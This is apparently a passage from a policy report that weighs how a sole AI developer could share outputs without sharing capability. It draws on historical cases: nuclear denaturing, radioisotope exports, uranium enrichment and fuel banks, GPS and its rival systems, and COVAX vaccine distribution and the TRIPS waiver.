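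The idea of denaturing caused enough public confusion that twelve scientists from the bomb project, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, issued a clarification, which the Department of State published in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They thought that building a separation plant and processing enough material would take one to three years, but that the delay could be less than a year if a country already had a secret plant. They wrote that denaturing would help but could not provide safety by itself.

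The idea was partly right for uranium. Nobody can make a bomb from ordinary reactor fuel, which is about 95% uranium-238. But engineers later developed centrifuges that separate isotopes in much smaller buildings than Oak Ridge needed, and with far less electricity, so a state can now hide an enrichment plant.

The idea was wrong for plutonium. Plutonium from power reactors contains isotopes that make a bomb harder to design, but almost any mixture will work, according to *Reactor-Grade & Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* from CCNR, a Canadian group critical of nuclear power. The Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* describes a successful American test in 1962 with a yield below 20 kilotons. The physicist Alexander DeVolpi suspects that the plutonium in that test was purer than what power stations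 produce. If so, the test is weaker evidence, but J. Carson Mark, who ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos for decades, also concluded from the physics that reactor plutonium can be used in a bomb.

A sole developer that removed the dangerous part of a result before release, such as the reaction conditions from a synthesis route, would be relying on something like denaturing. It would have to estimate how long a capable state would need to restore the missing part, and better tools could shorten that time after the release. Lilienthal's consultants wanted the international authority to keep reconsidering what counted as safe. That is sensible for reactors because inspectors can shut them down, but it does little once people have downloaded a file.

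### American radioisotopes abroad

The Soviet Union rejected the American version of the plan, and by the autumn of 1947 the United Nations talks had stalled. By then the United States had begun to export radioisotopes, the product that the consultants thought safest.

A radioisotope is an unstable isotope that gives off radiation as it decays. A biologist can feed a plant radioactive phosphorus and follow where it goes, and doctors use radioactive iodine to treat the thyroid. From August 1946 a reactor at Oak Ridge made radioisotopes in large amounts, but only for American buyers. *Radioisotopes as political instruments, 1946–1953* (Creager 2009) describes the resentment this caused. An American working in Copenhagen reported that European biologists now saw the United States as somewhat like the Soviet Union in scientific matters. By mid-1947, 96 foreign requests were waiting, 73 of them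 for medical research or treatment.

The five members of the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which Lilienthal now chaired, had to decide whether to allow the exports. None of the isotopes on the proposed list could directly help to build a weapon, but experience with them might help foreign scientists develop atomic energy, and the AEC could not control where a sample went next. In favor of exports, the commissioners considered goodwill, access to foreign uranium ore and intelligence. For example, if a well-known physicist never ordered any isotopes, it might be worth finding out what he was working on. Canada had also just started a large reactor and could soon become a rival supplier. In August 1947 the commissioners voted four to one for exports, with Lewis Strauss, a financier and admiral, opposed.

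Foreign scientists could buy 28 radioisotopes. They had to use each sample only for its stated purpose, report their results every six months and let qualified scientists from any country visit. Creager points out that this opened their laboratories to American intelligence. The AEC had sent 356 shipments by the end of 1948, about 90% of them for medicine and physiology.

Strauss had asked for a monthly record of every export, and in the spring of 1949 he found that the AEC had sent one millicurie of radioactive iron to the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. The Establishment wanted to study steel for high temperatures, which might be used in jet engines. Strauss thought the shipment broke the Atomic Energy Act, and at congressional hearings in June he spoke of the spread of "knowledge on atomic energy", as if sending a material were the same as sending secret information. Oppenheimer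 told the hearings that isotopes were no more useful to military atomic energy than a shovel.

Oppenheimer had the better argument. People use shovels to build reactors, so a product isn't dangerous just because it could contribute something to a weapons programme. The iron brought Norway no closer to a bomb, and Norway was already planning its own reactor, which started up in 1951. But Strauss was right that the AEC could not control where its isotopes ended up. He had written in 1947 that because it could not know where they would go, it should not ship them anywhere if it would not ship them to Russia. The developer of an AI system also can't know where the outputs in a standing release will end up, so it has to judge the release as if its least trusted reader had asked for it.

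The United States lost influence because of the restrictions. Britain and Canada sold isotopes at similar prices with fewer conditions, and within a year of starting its programme Britain was exporting more than Oak Ridge. In 1951 the AEC dropped its limits on industrial uses. Many radioisotopes decay quickly (half of a sample of iodine-131 is gone in eight days), so hospitals have to keep reordering, and the supplier can keep attaching conditions. This gave the AEC real leverage only until its customers could buy elsewhere. Members of a treaty that allowed only one AI laboratory would have no other supplier.

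### From Atoms for Peace to fuel without enrichment

In December 1953 President Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace, a programme to spread civilian nuclear technology. The United States went from selling isotopes to helping other countries build the reactors that make them. Canada supplied India with a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both for peaceful purposes, but India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear explosion in 1974.

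Suppliers became stricter after that. They now usually offer a reactor and its fuel, but not the technology to enrich uranium or to extract plutonium from used fuel, which is called reprocessing. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that favours tighter controls, the United States has never directly transferred either technology to a state without nuclear weapons.

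Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. About seven in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, and nearly all the others are uranium-238. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift outwards, leaving the gas near the centre very slightly richer in uranium-235. Hundreds or thousands of centrifuges repeat this step. The table shows what happens to 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, assuming for simplicity that the plant loses no uranium-235. The last column uses the industry's standard measure of separation work and assumes that the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235.

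| Share of uranium-235 | Typical use | Atoms left of 1,000 | Share of the work needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Natural uranium | 1,000 | 0% |
| 4% | Most power stations | 175 | 74% |
| 20% | Some research and advanced reactors | 35 | 92% |
| 60% | Almost no civilian use | 12 | 98% |
| 90% | Weapons | 8 | 100% |

Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is done by the time it is suitable for a power station, as FDD (2026), a think tank that takes a hard line on Iran, also stresses. So a state with a civilian enrichment plant could produce material for a bomb fairly quickly, while a state with fuel but no centrifuges cannot use this head start. Supplying fuel without enrichment technology therefore has a sound technical basis.

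### Article IV and the fuel bank

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets five states keep nuclear weapons and bars all its other members from having them. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination". The treaty doesn't mention enrichment, but many governments think the right includes it, as long as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can check that enrichment plants make only fuel.

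In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers refuse enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any state that did not already have a working, full-scale plant. States that renounced these technologies would get reliable access to fuel. Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, opposed this and similar schemes. The NPT already allowed only some states to have nuclear weapons, and the schemes would also have permanently divided states into makers and buyers of fuel. The nuclear powers had promised in the treaty to negotiate disarmament but had not disarmed, so the others saw little reason to make a further concession. Some countries with uranium, such as South Africa, also hoped to sell enriched uranium one day instead of ore.

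Countries had grounds to distrust American promises of nuclear fuel. The United States agreed in 1963 to fuel India's Tarapur power station, but stopped after India conducted a nuclear test, which Americans saw as a breach of faith, and Congress passed a new law. In 1974 the United States also stopped taking new enrichment orders because its plants were fully booked, turning away customers who had done nothing wrong.

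The IAEA's board approved a fuel bank in 2010, but only in a form that left states' right to enrich uranium untouched. The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in eastern Kazakhstan, enough to run one large reactor, which could power a big city for three years. The IAEA calls it a last resort for states that exceptional circumstances prevent from getting fuel from the market or any other supplier. Donors pledged $150 million to set it up and run it until 2036, and the IAEA lists the European Union, the United States, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates among them.

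Nobody has ever drawn on the IAEA's uranium bank, according to the plant's operator in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. The bank could still be useful, as insurance can be without a claim. But no state seems to have dropped plans for enrichment because of it, and a stock for one reactor would not last long if a major supplier cut off several countries at once. A sole AI developer could not easily offer even this much insurance because, unlike uranium, answers can't be stockpiled before members ask the questions.

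### How many countries import their fuel

The US Geological Survey counts 416 power reactors in 31 countries. Seventeen of these countries run reactors on enriched uranium but have no enrichment plant, so they import all of it. They include South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. Another six (Brazil, India, Iran, Japan, Pakistan and the United States) can enrich uranium but still import most of the enriched uranium their power stations use. So 23 of the 31 depend mainly on foreign enrichment. China, France, Russia, Britain and the Netherlands have large enrichment plants, and Argentina, Canada and Romania run their reactors mostly on natural uranium. Some of the importers, including South Korea, make their own fuel rods from the enriched uranium they buy.

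The nuclear record is fairly encouraging for output-only sharing. Seventeen countries, most of those with nuclear power, have never built the dangerous part of the technology, and none of them has nuclear weapons of its own today.

However, buying enrichment is also much cheaper for most of them. A large reactor needs roughly 125,000 units of enrichment work a year, which would cost $25 million at $200 each. That is about 6% of the roughly $400 million its electricity would sell for at five cents per kilowatt-hour. A country that built its own enrichment plant to save part of that cost would probably lose money unless it had many reactors.

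Customers can also choose between suppliers. Russia's Rosatom, France's Orano, and the British, German and Dutch company Urenco provide most of the enrichment for other countries. Ukraine could stop buying Russian fuel after Russia's 2022 invasion because the American company Westinghouse had already learned to make fuel rods for Ukraine's Soviet-designed reactors. And apart from a few states such as the Emirates, the importers have not formally promised never to enrich uranium.

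### The Emirates, Iran and Saudi Arabia

In a 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, terms that American officials came to call the "gold standard". It then bought four South Korean reactors, which now supply about a quarter of its electricity. The agreement lets the country ask for new terms if the United States offers a neighbour a better deal.

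Iran made the opposite choice, even though Russia supplies the fuel for its only nuclear power station, at Bushehr, and takes it back after use. Iranian officials can point to their experience with Eurodif, a French-led enrichment project. Iran lent it $1 billion in the 1970s and acquired a stake of about 10%, but after the 1979 revolution it never received any enriched uranium. This explains why a government might want its own source of fuel, but not why Iran enriched uranium to 60%, far beyond what Bushehr needs. Oninvest's *Kazakhstan can accept Iranian uranium reserves* puts the stock at about 440 kg, believed to lie under nuclear sites that the United States bombed in June 2025. By the IAEA's rule of thumb, that would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched a little further, though Iran denies wanting any.

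Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again in February 2026. After an April ceasefire, Iran and the United States set a 17 August deadline for a nuclear agreement, but they missed it. On 7 December the head of Iran's atomic agency said that no IAEA inspectors were in the country and that the supreme leader had not authorised nuclear talks, according to Xinhua's *Iran's atomic chief says nuclear talks not authorized by supreme leader* (2026). He also complained that the IAEA should be supporting equal access to nuclear technology. Iran's foreign minister left open the possibility of diplomacy, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026). Kazakhstan has offered to store Iran's enriched uranium near the fuel bank, but a senior Iranian official insists that it will stay in Iran, according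 to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

Saudi Arabia has no power reactors yet but wants to make its own nuclear fuel, starting from ore. J Street's *What to Know About the US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement* explains that it resisted giving up enrichment permanently, and the agreement it signed with the United States in July 2026 doesn't require it to. The two governments will spend two years studying whether to enrich uranium in Saudi Arabia, at first to no more than 5%. After a further study, the limit could rise to 20%. Davenport (2026) reports in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* that President Trump has demanded that Saudi Arabia recognise Israel, a condition that isn't in the agreement. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) said in early December that the agreement would probably take effect that month.

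One option is a "black box", a plant in Saudi Arabia that Americans would build and run without letting Saudi staff see the technology. The Arms Control Association warns that information could still leak, and that Saudi Arabia could seize the plant if relations broke down. A sealed data centre running the sole developer's model on a member's territory would have the same weaknesses, and a thief could copy the model much faster than anyone could copy a centrifuge.

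Rivalry probably explains Saudi Arabia's position better than economics does, since an IAEA and Nuclear Energy Agency survey called its uranium deposits "severely uneconomic" to mine. The crown prince said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible. If Saudi Arabia starts to enrich uranium, the Emirates could ask for the same terms. States seem to find it much easier to renounce a capability when their rivals renounce it too.

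### Studies of nuclear aid and weapons programmes

Political scientists disagree about whether peaceful nuclear aid makes weapons programmes more likely. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that had received aid were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, especially if they also faced military threats. This held even for help that seems harmless, such as training scientists. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, found that countries were more likely to pursue weapons if they had received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle from the IAEA.

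A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for reactors and training, so the aid may result from its weapons plans rather than cause them. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig argues that the danger comes mainly from transfers of bomb designs, weapons-grade material, and enrichment or reprocessing plants. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller concludes that the link between nuclear power and weapons is overstated. Nuclear power gives a state skills useful for making weapons, but it also draws attention to any secret work and makes sanctions more damaging, because the state could lose its foreign fuel and equipment.

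All of these estimates depend on a small number of events. Depending on the definition, 15 to 20 countries started weapons programmes between the 1940s and 2000. Counting each country once for every year gives about 7,000 cases, so the average risk of a country starting a programme was roughly one in 400 a year. Reclassifying two or three doubtful programmes could noticeably change the results. A large relative effect can also be small in absolute terms. If aid tripled a yearly risk of one in 1,000, about 9% of the countries that received it would start a programme within 30 years, compared with 3% of the others.

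These studies are mostly about reactors, training and technology, so they provide little evidence about supplying fuel alone. Fuhrmann's results suggest that sharing even civilian know-how is risky. If Kroenig is right, a supplier can share quite a lot as long as it withholds the few technologies that matter most. Neither view gives much reason to worry about a country that only buys fuel rods.

### Fuel rods and files

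A reactor needs new fuel every year or two, so the supplier can refuse the next delivery if the customer breaks the rules. This makes the customer more careful but also more dependent. A sole AI developer could not take back results it had already published, so it could threaten only to withhold future ones.

Inspectors can also keep count of fuel by weighing it, sealing it, filming the storage pools and comparing the records with what they find. They can allow small amounts because a bomb needs many kilograms of material. By contrast, copying a file leaves the original in place, so no inventory would reveal the theft, and one copy of a nerve agent recipe is as dangerous as a thousand. The developer has no equivalent of the IAEA's inspections once a dangerous result has left the laboratory.

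Suppliers can sell thousands of tonnes of nuclear fuel without revealing how to make it, just as manufacturers can sell the jet engines discussed in the Bucy report. A sole AI developer could do the same with a weather forecast, but not with an algorithm or a synthesis route.

For civilian purposes, enriched uranium is also a much closer substitute for an enrichment plant than AI outputs are for an AI system. A country that buys enriched uranium gets nearly all the civilian benefit of having its own plant, usually for less money. It mainly gives up independence and the option of a bomb. A country that receives AI outputs gives up those too, but it also loses the chance to ask its own questions, which may be worth more than any list of answers. If Iran and Saudi Arabia would not settle for fuel, some states will probably find AI outputs even harder to accept.

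## GPS and the states that built their own systems

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is offered on more generous terms than nuclear fuel. The United States pays for the satellites, and anyone can use the civilian signal for free. Most states have accepted this and not built their own systems. The European Union, China, Russia and India also use GPS, but each has paid for a system that it controls.

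### The signal and what the United States kept

About 30 GPS satellites orbit at a height of roughly 20,000 km. Each carries atomic clocks and broadcasts the time and its position. A receiver works out how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies this by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. Three distances would fix the receiver's position if its clock were perfect, but its clock is a cheap one, so it needs a fourth satellite to correct for the error. A clock error of a millionth of a second changes the measured distance by 300 metres.

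GPS users get the signal and a published description of it, which any company can use to build receivers. The United States keeps control of the satellites and reserves an encrypted military signal for its own forces and chosen allies. Because the public signal can also guide weapons, American export rules restrict receivers designed to work at the speed and altitude of a missile.

The Space Review's *The origin of civilian uses of GPS* shows that the Pentagon always meant to share a GPS signal with civilians. In a 1973 memo, the Pentagon told the designers to consider civilian needs. A 1974 plan described an unencrypted signal for both military and civil users, and some civilians were using GPS before 1983. The usual account, given in Nextgov's *How a 1983 Plane Crash Helped Speed Up Civilian Use of GPS* (2014), is that the Reagan administration sped up civilian use after the Soviet military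 shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, killing all 269 people on board. With his announcement, Reagan mainly assured other countries that they could count on the signal.

Under a policy called Selective Availability, the Pentagon degraded the civilian GPS signal by having the satellites add small timing errors to it. Lopez reported in FlightGlobal that this limited civilians to an accuracy of about 100 metres, which improved to 10 metres or better when the errors stopped in May 2000. Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, explained that the military could now deny GPS in a single region instead of making it worse for everyone. In 2007 the government decided to buy future satellites without the feature.

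By then users had found a way to correct the errors. A ground station at a precisely known position can measure the error in the signal and broadcast a correction. By 1999 the US Coast Guard was doing this for ships, cancelling errors that another part of the US government had added. Members of an AI treaty would find it much harder to detect outputs that the sole developer had deliberately made worse. If the developer gave them its second-best drug candidates, they would have nothing to compare those candidates with.

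### Who built on GPS and who duplicated it

SBIC Noordwijk's *New report published by EUSPA* reports that 5.8 billion satellite navigation devices were in use in 2024. EUSPA, the EU's space programme agency, puts that year's revenue from devices and services at €300 billion and expects it to reach €580 billion by 2034. These figures cover all satellite navigation systems, but nearly all ordinary receivers use GPS, even if they also use other systems.

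O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues (2019) estimated that GPS was worth $1.4 trillion to the United States alone from 1984 to 2017, compared with the technologies people would otherwise have used. About 90% of this value came after 2010, when smartphones were spreading, according to RTI International, the research institute that did the study. A free output can therefore take decades to produce most of its value.

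About 160 of the UN's 193 members have neither a satellite navigation system nor a share in one. But the EU, China, Russia and India, which have their own systems, account for roughly 40% of the world's people and 40% of its economy. An AI treaty could follow the same pattern, with most states content with the free product except those most able to build their own AI systems.

| System | Start | Service | Cost to the state |
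|---|---|---|---|
| Galileo (EU) | Proposed in 1999 | Worldwide, from 2016 | About €19.5 billion budgeted for 2007–2027, including a smaller system that corrects GPS |
| BeiDou (China) | 1994 | China from 2000, Asia-Pacific from 2012, worldwide from 2020 | About $9 billion to $10.6 billion for 1994–2020, much of it planned rather than recorded spending |
| GLONASS (Soviet Union, then Russia) | First satellite in 1982 | Worldwide in 1996 and again from 2011 | Over 300 billion roubles (about $10 billion) planned for 2012–2020 |
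| NavIC (India) | Approved in 2006 | India and up to 1,500 km beyond | 14.2 billion rupees (about $310 million) approved at the start |

### Galileo and the American objections

The European Commission's *Galileo* (1999) made the official case for a European system. Europe would otherwise have no control over a service that its transport safety depended on. The United States might change the service or start charging for it, and Europe could not build an alternative quickly. European companies might also miss out on a market that the Commission expected to reach €40 billion by 2005.

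The Commission thought a joint system with other powers would probably be cheapest, and it asked the United States for a share of control over GPS. The Americans refused, mainly for military reasons. They said they would consider issuing a statement of intent if Europe adopted GPS as its standard. The statement would cover keeping the signal free, ending the deliberate errors and giving notice before any planned withdrawal. The offer was weak because a statement of intent is not binding, and President Clinton had already committed the country in 1996 to ending the errors by 2006.

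In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the American deputy defence secretary, wrote to European defence ministers about Galileo. Times Higher Education's *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo* (2002) reproduces a Commission note that explains his concern. Galileo's encrypted signal for governments and police would use frequencies that the United States wanted for its new military signal, so American forces could not jam Galileo on a battlefield without also jamming their own signal.

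The Commission suspected that the letter was mainly meant to protect an American monopoly. Within days, six countries, including Britain and Germany, opposed releasing €450 million for Galileo (Dombey, 2001). President Chirac of France warned that Europe could become a "vassal" (Agence Europe, 2001). General Richard Myers, the most senior American officer, insisted in The Independent's *US general fuels rift over Galileo satellite* that the objection was only about security.

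The settlement mostly supports Myers. In June 2004 the two sides agreed on signal designs that kept Galileo's encrypted signal separate from the American military one, so either side could jam one without losing the other. The United States dropped its opposition. According to the Office of Space Commerce's *GPS-Galileo Agreement*, the two sides also promised to consult each other before making any navigation system compulsory, and not to discriminate in trade.

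The European Commission had hoped that companies would pay for part of Galileo, but it is hard to make money competing with a free product like GPS. By 2007 the negotiations with industry were failing, and in *Galileo at a Cross-Road* (2007) the Commission asked governments for a political decision. They chose to pay for the satellites themselves. The Commission had estimated in 1999 that the system would cost €2.2 billion to €2.9 billion. The much larger sum in the table also covers operation and newer satellites, so not all of the difference is overspending.

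### BeiDou and the missiles of 1996

*China's BeiDou Navigation Satellite System in the New Era* (2022), from China's State Council Information Office, describes BeiDou as part of the country's strategy for national security and for economic and social development, and praises self-reliance. Wilson, an American government analyst, writes in *China's Alternative to GPS and its Implications for the United States* (2017) that China aimed to end its military's reliance on GPS, build an industry and gain prestige.

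China started work on BeiDou in 1994, two years before the Taiwan Strait crisis that is often said to have prompted it. During the crisis, China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan and supposedly lost track of two of them because the United States had interfered with GPS. The source is one unnamed retired officer, whom Chan quoted 13 years later in *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*. Nobody has published evidence of the interference. At most, the alleged interference might explain why China later extended a system for its own territory to the whole world.

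An incident in 1993 fits the dates better. The United States suspected a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship was stuck in the Indian Ocean for 24 days, and China accused the Americans of jamming the ship's GPS, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *BeiDou And Strategic Advancements in PRC Space Navigation* (2024). The jamming, too, is only an allegation. Neither incident is needed to explain the decision, since Wilson reports that the Chinese military had worried about relying on a foreign system since the mid-1980s, and the Gulf War of 1991 then showed what GPS could do for an army.

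BeiDou has since weakened American control over who gets precise navigation, because China can now supply it to countries the United States would refuse. The Jamestown Foundation reports that China gave access to BeiDou's military-grade service to Pakistan in 2018 and to Iran in 2021.

### GLONASS, NavIC and the Kargil story

The Soviet Union launched its first GLONASS satellite before Reagan's announcement, so the system began as ordinary Cold War competition. Russia's later decision to rebuild it is better evidence of what states want. GLONASS fell into disrepair in the late 1990s, and Russia restored it even though it could have relied on GPS, which became far more accurate in 2000. A 2007 presidential decree made the civilian signal free, with social and economic development as the stated purpose, but Russia's armed forces also depend on GLONASS.

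Indian newspapers often trace NavIC to the 1999 war with Pakistan in the mountains around Kargil. According to a press account reproduced in Brown Pundits' *Kargil War* (2014), the Indian military asked the United States for GPS data on the area and the United States refused. Lele (2016), a retired Indian air force officer who studies space policy, found no public official information about any refusal, only media references to it.

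The story is also technically odd. India didn't need permission to receive the civilian signal, which was inaccurate for everyone at the time. ThePrint's *India's NavIC is not fully functional even after 27 years* (2026) repeats a version in which GPS would have shown where Pakistani soldiers were, but GPS satellites only broadcast signals and can't observe anything. India may have asked for something else, such as the military signal or satellite photographs. The government approved NavIC only seven years after the war, and even the 2014 account says India had felt the need for its own system earlier. The evidence for the refusal is poor, but many Indians believe the story, and it helps to justify the programme.

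NavIC also shows that a state can seek independence without achieving it. Some of its satellites were idle for years because India had neglected the ground network and receivers, according to The Space Review. Satellite clocks also failed, and some launches went wrong. By July 2026 only three satellites still worked fully, though a receiver needs four, and India's armed forces were relying on GPS and GLONASS.

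### Which motives free AI outputs would leave unmet

Fear of being cut off from GPS was a reasonable motive for a large economy to build its own system. The Office of Space Commerce's *DOC Study on Economic Benefits of GPS* reports that losing GPS could cost the United States about $1 billion a day. If the EU would lose a similar amount, Galileo, which costs roughly €0.9 billion a year, would pay for itself by preventing one 30-day outage every 30 years. It would not help in a solar storm that disabled both systems. For a country with a hundredth of the EU's economy, an equally expensive system would have to prevent about 100 days of outage a year to pay for itself, which is why small countries don't build them.

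Publishing AI outputs would remove part of the fear of being cut off. A supplier can cut off access to GPS or a forecast service, but not to a vaccine design that a health ministry has already downloaded. The sole developer could still withhold new designs, and the country would then gradually fall behind, with no alternative supplier like GLONASS or Galileo. Some states would want a small AI programme of their own as insurance, just as others have wanted their own uranium enrichment.

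Free outputs would do least to satisfy the military motive for building a rival system. All four rivals to GPS have a restricted signal for government or military users. Even Galileo, which the Commission presented in 1999 largely as a transport project, had a defence purpose. In a 2002 note, the Commission warned that without Galileo, Europe would "lose our autonomy in defence" within 20 to 30 years. A sole developer that released only peaceful outputs would deliberately leave this need unmet. States might accept that if nobody's army could use the model. If the host state's army could use it, the other members would be worse off than Europe was with GPS, because most European countries had access to an ally's military signal.

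Access to an ally's system can reduce a state's need to build its own. In 2018, while negotiating its exit from the EU, Britain expected to lose access to Galileo's encrypted service and set aside £92 million to plan its own system. It dropped the plan in 2020 but kept its access to the American military GPS signal.

Helping industry was a weaker reason to build satellites than the Commission claimed. In 2012, when Galileo was not yet working, American companies had 31% of the world market for receivers and related services, Japanese companies 26% and European companies 25.8%, according to Wilson. Japan had endorsed GPS as a global standard in the 1990s and had no global system of its own. Open signals and published specifications were enough for its companies to compete. Free protein structures could likewise support a drug industry anywhere, but they would not give a country an industry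 that builds advanced AI, which the ban would reserve for one laboratory.

Shared products would also bring a state little prestige. President Xi Jinping called BeiDou one of China's important achievements of the past 40 years, but no leader could claim a downloaded file as a national achievement. A share in running the laboratory might give a state some prestige and ease its fear of being cut off. Europe asked for that kind of share in GPS before it decided to build Galileo.

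The United States lost little by refusing to share control of GPS, because a second navigation system did little harm. Receivers that use several systems are more accurate and reliable, especially in cities, and GPS kept its users. A second advanced AI laboratory would break the ban, so the state hosting the sole developer would have much more to lose by refusing to share control.

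## Covid-19 vaccine doses and the technology to make them

During the Covid-19 pandemic, rich countries and international agencies promised poorer countries vaccine doses but not the means of making them. A dose can go to only one person, unlike a GPS signal, which any number of people can use at once. The doses arrived late, and more than 100 countries eventually supported a demand for the right to produce their own.

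### What COVAX promised and delivered

COVAX was a scheme to buy vaccines jointly and divide them fairly. The World Health Organization (WHO) ran it with UNICEF, the vaccine alliance Gavi, and CEPI, which pays for vaccine development. By the end of 2020, 190 countries and territories of all income levels had signed up, and 92 of the poorer ones could get doses free. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. At best, it hoped to vaccinate only 20% of its target populations that year, according to *Global COVID-19 Vaccine Inequity*.

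| Period | Doses expected | Doses delivered |
|---|---|---|
| To the end of March 2021 | Up to 100 million | 38 million |
| First half of 2021, African countries only | 66 million | 18.2 million |
| To the end of 2021 | 2 billion | 957 million |
| To the end of 2023 | – | Nearly 2 billion |

The March figures come from *The Race for Global Equitable Access to COVID-19 Vaccines*. The 957 million figure comes from *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity*, which also compares countries by income. By December 2021, low-income countries had received 73 million of the 9.72 billion doses given worldwide, or about one for every ten people. High- and upper-middle-income countries had received 6.25 billion, or roughly 1.7 per person.

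COVAX's own doses went mostly to the countries in between. *COVID-19 Vaccines*, a study of the first vaccination campaigns, counts 804 million of the first 1.1 billion doses as going to lower-middle-income countries. (Its monthly totals for early 2021 are far higher than anyone else's, so the figure may be unreliable.)

Gavi (2023), assessing its own scheme, reports that COVAX supplied 74% of all the doses that low-income countries received during the pandemic and prevented an estimated 2.7 million deaths. It also reports that 57% of people in the 92 poorer countries eventually had two doses, compared with 67% worldwide. The world average includes these countries, so the gap between them and the rich ones was wider than ten points. COVAX delivered about as many doses as it had promised, but two years late, when few people wanted them. Usher (2023), in *Gavi commits USD 1.65 billion for COVID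 vaccines*, reports that $2.7 billion of COVAX's money was unspent in mid-2023 and that demand was "close to zero".

### Why the doses came late

COVAX started without any money. It had raised $2 billion by November 2020, but rich countries had been signing contracts with manufacturers for months. Countries with 13% of the world's people had already reserved 51% of the doses, according to *From Necessity to Flexibility*, a history of the patent negotiations. Many of these countries also belonged to COVAX, so they were competing with it for doses.

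COVAX relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, which made AstraZeneca's vaccine under licence. In March 2021, as infections rose sharply in India, the government stopped most exports until November. Large deliveries from COVAX began in the third quarter of the year.

Donations filled part of the gap, but rich countries often gave away doses that they no longer needed and that were about to expire. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million donated doses, mostly because the doses were too close to expiring to be used in time.

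### The request for a patent waiver

India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization (WTO) for a different remedy on 2 October 2020, before any country had approved a vaccine from Pfizer, Moderna or AstraZeneca. The WTO's TRIPS agreement requires members to protect patents and other intellectual property. The request, published by the WTO as *Waiver from Certain Provisions of the TRIPS Agreement* (2020), would have suspended much of this duty for anything used to prevent, contain or treat Covid-19, until most of the world's people were immune. It covered patents, industrial designs, copyright and undisclosed information, including trade secrets.

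Eswatini and Kenya joined as sponsors within two weeks. Knowledge Ecology International's *WTO TRIPS Council (October 2020)* (2020) lists the African Group and the least developed countries among the early supporters. Most opponents were rich countries. The United States changed its position in May 2021 and backed a waiver for vaccines. It then negotiated a compromise with the European Union, India and South Africa.

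The WTO adopted a much narrower decision on 17 June 2022. It lets a developing country authorise a company to make Covid-19 vaccines without the patent holder's consent, and without asking for it first, which TRIPS already allowed in an emergency. The main change was that the company may export any share of its output to other developing countries, whereas TRIPS normally requires it to supply mainly its home market. The decision lasts five years and encourages countries that can already make the vaccines to promise not to use it. Knowledge Ecology International, which campaigns for cheaper medicines, called the result "a narrow and temporary exception to an export restriction, not a waiver".

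Rutschman (2022), in *Ministerial Decision on the Trips Agreement (WTO)*, points out that the decision does nothing about trade secrets or the unwritten skills needed to produce vaccines on a large scale. Apparently no government has used it.

### Patents or know-how

The best argument for the waiver is that a company won't spend tens of millions of dollars on a production line if a patent holder may sue as soon as the line is ready. Governments could already override patents, but only one country and one product at a time, and a single vaccine can involve many patents with different owners. A waiver in late 2020 would have removed the risk of a lawsuit early enough for new factories to matter. Supporters could also point out that the companies taught outsiders when it suited them. The Swiss contractor Lonza began making Moderna's vaccine within months of signing a contract in 2020, and AstraZeneca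 had passed its process to the Serum Institute.

Opponents thought the waiver was "both unnecessary and counterproductive", in the words of Think Global Health, an American online magazine. A patent doesn't explain everything a factory has to do, and a badly made vaccine can harm healthy people. Albert Bourla, Pfizer's chief executive, wrote in May 2021 that its vaccine needed 280 materials and components from 19 countries. He feared that inexperienced manufacturers would compete for these scarce supplies and get fewer doses out of them. Bourla had an obvious financial interest in opposing the waiver, but supplies were in fact short.

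In October 2020, Moderna promised not to enforce its Covid-19 patents while the pandemic lasted, yet nobody brought a copy of its vaccine to market. This suggests that removing patents would not have produced many more mRNA vaccines in 2021. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the promise was temporary and did not cover other companies' patents.

A waiver for trade secrets would not have solved this either, because it would have freed governments from the duty to protect a company's secrets without making the company teach anyone. The South Centre (2020), a research organisation of developing countries, strongly supported the waiver but also described the transfer of know-how as fundamental to increasing production.

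Patents matter much more for pills than for vaccines, since a competent chemist can usually work out how to make a small molecule once its structure is public. But the WTO's June 2022 decision relaxed patent rules only for vaccines, where patents were probably the smaller obstacle. Members gave themselves six months to decide whether to extend the decision to treatments and tests, and never agreed to do so.

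### The mRNA hub in Cape Town

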